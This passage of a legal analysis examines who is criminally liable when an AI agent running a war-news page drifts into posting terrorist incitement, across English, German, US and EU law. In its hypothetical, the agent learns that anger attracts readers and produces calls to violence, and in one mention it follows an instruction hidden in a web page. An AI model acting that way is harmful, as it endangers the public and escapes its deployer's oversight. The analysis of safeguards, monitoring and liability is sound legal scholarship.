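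The diagram would be useful in a case with many companies, and a record showing that a developer left out basic safeguards is good evidence of carelessness. But the framework is much safer as a guide to where investigators should look than as a substitute for proof of a guilty mind. The logs from the war page, for example, may show that the agent learned on day three that anger attracts readers, but the deployer may never have seen those logs. A court that treated the agent's predictions as the deployer's foresight would convict the deployer of recklessness without proof that the deployer knew of the risk.

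### The model of self-driving cars

Parliament has already legislated to move responsibility from the user to a company for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally not guilty of an offence that results from how the car drives itself. An authorised company answers for the driving instead, mainly to a regulator that can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. Companies can still be prosecuted for giving the authorities false safety information or withholding safety information, with heavier penalties if somebody is killed or seriously injured. The government expects to bring the Act fully into force in 2027.

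The scheme is attractive after the Uber case, in which prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat and not the company. It also places the duty on whoever is best able to improve the system. An equivalent scheme for AI agents would make a registered company answerable for whatever the agent published and protect deployers who used the agent as intended.

The comparison with self-driving cars fails in several ways. A regulator approves the car before anyone may use it, and one company takes responsibility for the whole vehicle. An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third party's fine-tuning, and people can assemble one at home without approval. Requiring approval before an agent could publish would come close to licensing the press, because the regulator would be judging political speech. Protecting the deployer would also be a mistake when the deployer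 wanted the incitement, since a bland instruction would count as ordinary use.

### Developers and tools abroad

Most proposals work better against a company with offices in London than against a stranger who puts an altered model online. Section 99 covers acts done outside the UK by UK nationals and UK bodies, and by UK residents if the act is also a crime in the country where they do it. It therefore does not cover a foreign developer who stays abroad and never supplies the tool in the UK. The offence of encouraging terrorism has no such limit, but the United States will not extradite people for conduct that is lawful there. Ofcom can fine a foreign company and ask a court to restrict access to its service in the UK, but neither measure removes a model that people have already downloaded.

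Prosecutors can act most easily against whoever connected the model to an account that British readers see, because that person is often within reach. A new offence could focus on the point when the danger becomes specific. Parliament could update the unused police notices in the *Terrorism Act 2006* so that the police, with a judge's approval to protect lawful speech, could send one electronically to the deployer and the supplier of the agent software. The notice would identify the criminal post and require them to stop the agent from publishing until they had dealt with the cause. Knowingly ignoring it would be an offence called disobeying the notice.

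Such an offence would avoid most of the objections to strict liability, because the defendant would know about the problem and be able to fix it. A court would not have to decide whether the deployer was still "publishing" on day nine, or whether failing to act was enough. But the offence would apply too late to cover the message on day six.

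## What the law implies for deployers, developers and model design

Parliament has not made it an offence to ignore a notice to stop an AI agent, so a court judging the war page would have to work out what each person knew and what precautions they took. Much of the evidence would come from decisions people made before the first post, such as whether to require approval before the agent published.

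### Private deployers

The safest choice for someone running an agent at home is to read every post before it goes out. At 20 posts a day, this takes a few minutes, and a deployer who did not want calls to violence would have deleted the message on day six. But a deployer who reads and approves the message can no longer plead ignorance, and has the knowledge that *R v ABJ* requires for the offence of expressing support for a banned group. Approval is also a new act, so the prosecution no longer has to connect a post on day six with a launch on day one. A deployer who approves posts in batches without opening them also performs this new act, but gets very little protection in return.

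Approval becomes impractical as agents get faster. Kolt argues that monitoring might not work for agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale, and nobody can check a thousand private messages an hour. A deployer can still cap the number of messages or restrict the agent to wording the deployer has already read.

Whether the deployer took a reasonable risk depends partly on which topics the agent can post about and which accounts it can interact with. An agent that may only post maps and summaries from named news agencies has little opportunity to praise an attack. Blocking contact with accounts run by banned groups matters most in the United States, where praise coordinated with such a group can become material support. A written block list proves that the deployer knew about the groups, but someone running a page about a war would struggle to deny that anyway.

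Alerts affect what the deployer knows. If an email on day four reports that a filter has blocked a call to violence, the deployer learns of the problem then, rather than from the reader on day seven. Doing nothing about the email would be strong evidence of recklessness. Switching alerts off avoids that evidence but is itself some evidence of recklessness, especially if the deployer does it just after an unwelcome alert.

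A working stop control matters most after the deployer has been warned. If a court applied *R v Miller* and asked whether the deployer took reasonable steps to end a danger they had created, it would expect more of someone who only had to press a button. Launching an agent with no means of stopping it is also harder to justify. The control should cancel posts already in the queue. If a deployer presses it in good faith and the agent still publishes a scheduled message, the deployer is probably not reckless about that message, because they believed they had removed the risk.

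### Business deployers

A company also has to decide who receives the alerts. Because section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* depends on the guilt of a senior manager, a media company may escape conviction if an alert about incitement goes only to a junior editor.

This gives companies a reason to keep bad news from senior staff, but doing so would be unwise. A manager who arranges not to receive alerts already suspects that they will report a problem. German authorities can fine a company whose leaders fail to supervise it, and American law attributes even a junior employee's crimes to the employer. The company would do better to give one person the authority to stop the agent, with a deputy for weekends, when the agent is still running.

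### Logs of instructions and actions

A full log records the deployer's instructions, the pages the agent read, its drafts and the time of every action. It may be the best protection for a deployer who suspected nothing, because it could show, for example, that the agent followed an instruction a stranger had hidden in a web page.

The same kind of log could help convict a different deployer if it showed that the agent asked on day five whether to continue with the angrier posts and the deployer typed "yes". It could also be evidence against the company that supplied the software if the company's system prompt told the agent to provoke people.

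English criminal law does not generally require a private deployer to keep logs, and the prosecution must prove its case whether or not they exist. But deleting logs to frustrate an investigation can amount to perverting the course of justice, which is more serious than routinely erasing old records every month. Logs can also contain illegal material. If the agent downloaded a weapons manual, a deployer who finds a copy in the log and keeps it may commit an offence under section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, so it is sensible to get legal advice or tell the police.

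### Makers of agent software

Most customers will probably keep the default settings, so the maker of the agent software in effect decides how many agents publish without approval. Requiring approval by default, and making customers click through a warning to switch it off, would help the maker show that it acted reasonably. It would also produce evidence against a customer who removed the safeguard.

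The company can also have a second model check every draft for terrorist content. At the invented rate of one criminal post in 10,000, a filter that catches 95% of such posts would cut the chance of incitement over nine days from about 1.8% to about 0.09%. If the agent has drifted to one criminal post in 100, the chance is 84% without the filter and almost 9% with it. Pausing the agent the first time the filter blocks a draft would cut the 9% to about 4%, and would give the deployer a reason to review what the agent has been writing.

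Filters block some lawful material and miss some unlawful material. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. A filter with the same bias could block lawful reporting from one side of the war and let through calls for violence from the other.

System prompts are easy to put before a jury as evidence, and they were used against the Alien Chat developers. An instruction to obey the law shows that the company thought about illegal posts, but may do little to prevent them. An instruction to stop and ask a human whenever a draft approves of violence is more useful, because the company can test whether the agent follows it.

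### Model developers

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is mainly relevant to whether its developer acted reasonably. The developer may have to prove that it did if prosecutors accuse it of assisting an offence under the *Serious Crime Act 2007*. Weakening the refusals to attract users who want violent propaganda would be evidence of a criminal purpose.

Refusal training is of limited use in the war page case, because nobody made a harmful request and the model wrote the message as a step towards a harmless goal. A developer that wants to prevent this has to train and test the model on long tasks, including tasks in which angry posts get better results. A good record on such tests would help the developer's defence. If the model produced incitement in a test and the developer released it unchanged, prosecutors would have evidence of a specific warning, which is usually missing in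 cases against developers.

Krook thinks a developer could be liable for criminal negligence when a user asks an agent to commit a crime. Negligence is not enough for the offence of encouraging terrorism, which requires at least recklessness. It could matter if somebody died, because gross negligence manslaughter does not require awareness of the risk, but the prosecution would have to show that the developer owed the victim a duty of care.

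### The safeguard dilemma

Taking a precaution can help prove that a person knew about the danger. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in German law. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars separately analysed a scenario in which someone in Germany downloads a general model and uses it to make images of child abuse. They then varied the facts, for example by changing the provider's terms of use, and settled their disagreements in joint meetings.

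In the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* (2026), legal scholars Svenja Wölfel and Brian Valerius conclude that the user is the main offender, but that the provider may be guilty of aiding the offence if it acted with at least conditional intent. A ban in the terms of use does not protect the provider. Wölfel says a ban may indicate intent, because it may show that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. Valerius says that explicitly allowing revealing images can also be evidence of aiding.

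The argument about bans is only half convincing. A ban shows that the provider thought about misuse, but it is weak evidence that the provider accepted it. A pool owner who puts up a "no diving" sign has not accepted that people will dive. A large developer would also find it hard to deny knowing about misuse when it discusses the problem in its own safety reports, so it would gain nothing by removing the ban.

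Deployers and developers can face criminal liability if they recognise a risk and then do too little about it. In a German case from 1955, two men planned to rob an acquaintance by choking him unconscious with a leather strap. They realised this might kill him, so they decided to hit him with a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst, they used the strap after all, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice held that they had intended his death, although they had not wanted it, because they understood the danger, as their choice of the sandbag proved, and still used the strap.

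English law leads to a similar result. Recklessness requires more than awareness of a risk, and a person who takes good precautions may reasonably run the risk that remains. The Passau study also finds that a provider with state-of-the-art content moderation is unlikely to be guilty of aiding if the moderation reduces the risk to a level criminal law tolerates. Missing or outdated moderation may suggest that the provider consciously accepted the risk. The dilemma is therefore most serious for a provider that writes a ban but does nothing to enforce it.

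A court is most likely to credit a precaution that was working before the post appeared and addressed the particular danger. Test results, records of blocked drafts and a quick response to the first failure would be persuasive. Terms of use and a general instruction to behave would carry much less weight. Steffen Herbold, who led the Passau team, said that safeguards must be effective. He questioned whether restricting Grok's image tool to paying users was enough when people could easily get around its protections.

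Not all of the study's conclusions apply to the war page. The study assumes that the user makes the images deliberately, and German law punishes aiding only if the main offender acted intentionally. If the deployer did not accept that the agent might incite violence, there is no intentional offence for the developer to aid. Safeguards for text are also harder to judge than safeguards for images, since the same sentence can be incitement on a militia's page and a quotation in a newspaper.

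German providers have faced prosecution over their users' conduct. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German internet business a suspended two-year prison sentence because customers could access child abuse material. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year, but according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, providers had no legal certainty until a new law in 2007.

### Open-weight models and people who modify them

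An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its publisher cannot add filters to a copy on someone else's computer, receive alerts from it or switch it off. But the publisher is much less likely than a hosting provider to know that a particular person is misusing the model. The Passau study advises providers to host their models so that they can respond to misuse, although it recognises that hosting may give them knowledge that increases their liability.

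According to the study, the safeguards on an open-weight model should be state of the art when the user downloads it, not just when the publisher releases it. A model released with good safeguards two years ago may fall short today, so a publisher that leaves it online unchanged takes a growing legal risk. The publisher can withdraw the model from its own page, but not the copies other people have made. The study also warns that German law may unintentionally criminalise researchers who share open-weight models, and suggests that policymakers could clarify which uses need less moderation.

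When a third party modifies a model, the study places responsibility for aiding primarily on whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the user. This is a good starting point, but a court could not apply it mechanically. Suppose a supporter of a banned group trains a model on propaganda, and a hobbyist then compresses the file so that it runs on a laptop. The hobbyist modified the model last, but it was the supporter who wanted it to produce calls to violence.

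Anyone who modifies a model for an innocent purpose should rerun the original safety tests, because training on one subject can change how the model behaves on others. Good results would support the modifier's claim to have seen no danger, but it would be reckless to connect a model with bad results to a public account without fixing the problem. A record of the training data would help show that the purpose was innocent.

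### Duties that apply without criminal fault

Regulators can act against some companies without proving that anyone had a guilty mind. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784*, a national authority can order a hosting service, such as a social network, to remove terrorist content or block access to it throughout the EU within one hour of receiving the order. The Council of the EU's *Terrorist content online* describes this content as material that incites terrorist acts, gives instructions for offences or solicits participation in terrorist groups. Penalties for systematic breaches can reach 4% of turnover.

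This definition concerns the material and not its author's state of mind, so the message on day six would qualify even if no human intended it. The order requires the social network to remove only that post, so the agent can still write another. The network must normally tell the account holder about the removal, unless the authority requires temporary secrecy. A deployer who reads that notification can no longer claim not to know about the danger. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, a service must take specific measures to prevent the spread of terrorist content if an authority decides that the service is exposed to it, for example after two orders within 12 months.

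#### The Online Safety Act

In the UK, section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires social networks to use proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering terrorist content, and to remove it swiftly once they know about it. The Act sets no one-hour limit for removal. These duties have been in force since March 2025, according to Woodhouse's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). A reader who reports the war page to the platform on day seven therefore triggers the removal duty, whereas warning only the deployer does not.

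Under section 192 of the Act, a platform must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. Under the Act's rule for bots, a platform that knows nothing about the deployer can infer intention or recklessness from a call to murder. It can no longer do so if it learns that the deployer suspected nothing, but most platforms ban such posts in their own rules, so the post would probably come down anyway.

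A platform could have a duty to remove a call to murder posted by a user's AI agent but not the same call posted by its own chatbot. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) confirms that the rules treat AI content shared by users the same way as human-written content. But Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* points out that output from an account the provider controls is not user-generated content.

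On 8 December 2026 the government began to address the gaps by opening a consultation on extending the illegal content duties to more AI services, including tools that act on a user's behalf (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The duties could then cover the makers of agent software. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

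The ministers' power applies only to internet services, so it may not cover a model running offline on a laptop. Hall noted in the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Round 2* that the power does not make it illegal to possess or share a tool designed to create illegal content.

#### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever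 is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

These duties do not make a developer responsible for each post, but the Passau study argues that whether a provider complied with them may help a court decide if it acted with intent. The evidence would be much worse for a provider that identified incitement by agents as likely in its risk assessment and then did nothing than for one that banned it in its terms of use.

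Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have required businesses to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which would include a company's page about a war. People using AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt. Businesses need not label text that a human has reviewed and for which a person or company takes editorial responsibility, but accepting that responsibility would undermine the English defence that a post did not express the deployer's views.

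AI companies must also mark their systems' output so that software can detect it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If a mark survives and shows that a model wrote an extremist message, it would support the defence of a deployer accused of typing it personally. The Omnibus also banned AI practices involving child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images, but not tools for writing terrorist propaganda.

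Some AI services have further duties because of their size. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risk that ChatGPT spreads illegal content. This duty does not cover every agent built on an OpenAI model.

### Who is exposed on the war page

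The table assumes that each person acts in the country named at the top of the column and that nobody carries out an attack after reading the posts. For Germany, the most relevant offence is section 111 of the Criminal Code, under which publicly calling for a crime carries up to five years in prison even if nobody responds.

| Actor | England | Germany | United States | Fact that would change the answer |
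|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer who wanted the posts | Guilty of encouraging terrorism | Probably guilty of publicly calling for crimes | Solicitation charge possible but difficult; incitement unlikely | A call for immediate violence would make incitement much easier to prove in the US |
| Deployer who suspected they might appear | Probably guilty from day six | Guilty if they accepted the possibility | Probably no offence | Effective checks from day one |
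| Deployer who never thought of it | Not guilty over the launch; probably guilty over the second message | Possibly guilty over the second message, if they accepted a repeat | Probably no offence | No warning on day seven |
| Business deployer | Guilty if a senior manager is | No criminal liability, but a fine is possible | Guilty if an employee commits a crime partly for its benefit | Which staff knew about the posts |
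| Maker of the agent software | Low risk, rising if it ignores a warning | Low risk | Very low risk | Helping this customer evade moderation |
| Developer of the general model | Very low risk | Very low risk | Very low risk | Adapting the model for a banned group |
| Publisher of an open-weight model | Very low risk | Low risk, rising if its safeguards are outdated | Very low risk | Releasing it in order to spread terrorist content |
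| Supporter who trained a model on propaganda and disguised it | Guilty of encouraging terrorism | Probably guilty of acting through the unsuspecting deployer | Possibly no offence if independent of the group | Coordination with a listed group, which could be material support in the US |
| Person who modified a model for innocent reasons | Not guilty if unaware of the danger | Not guilty if unaware of the danger | Probably no offence | Test results showing calls to violence |
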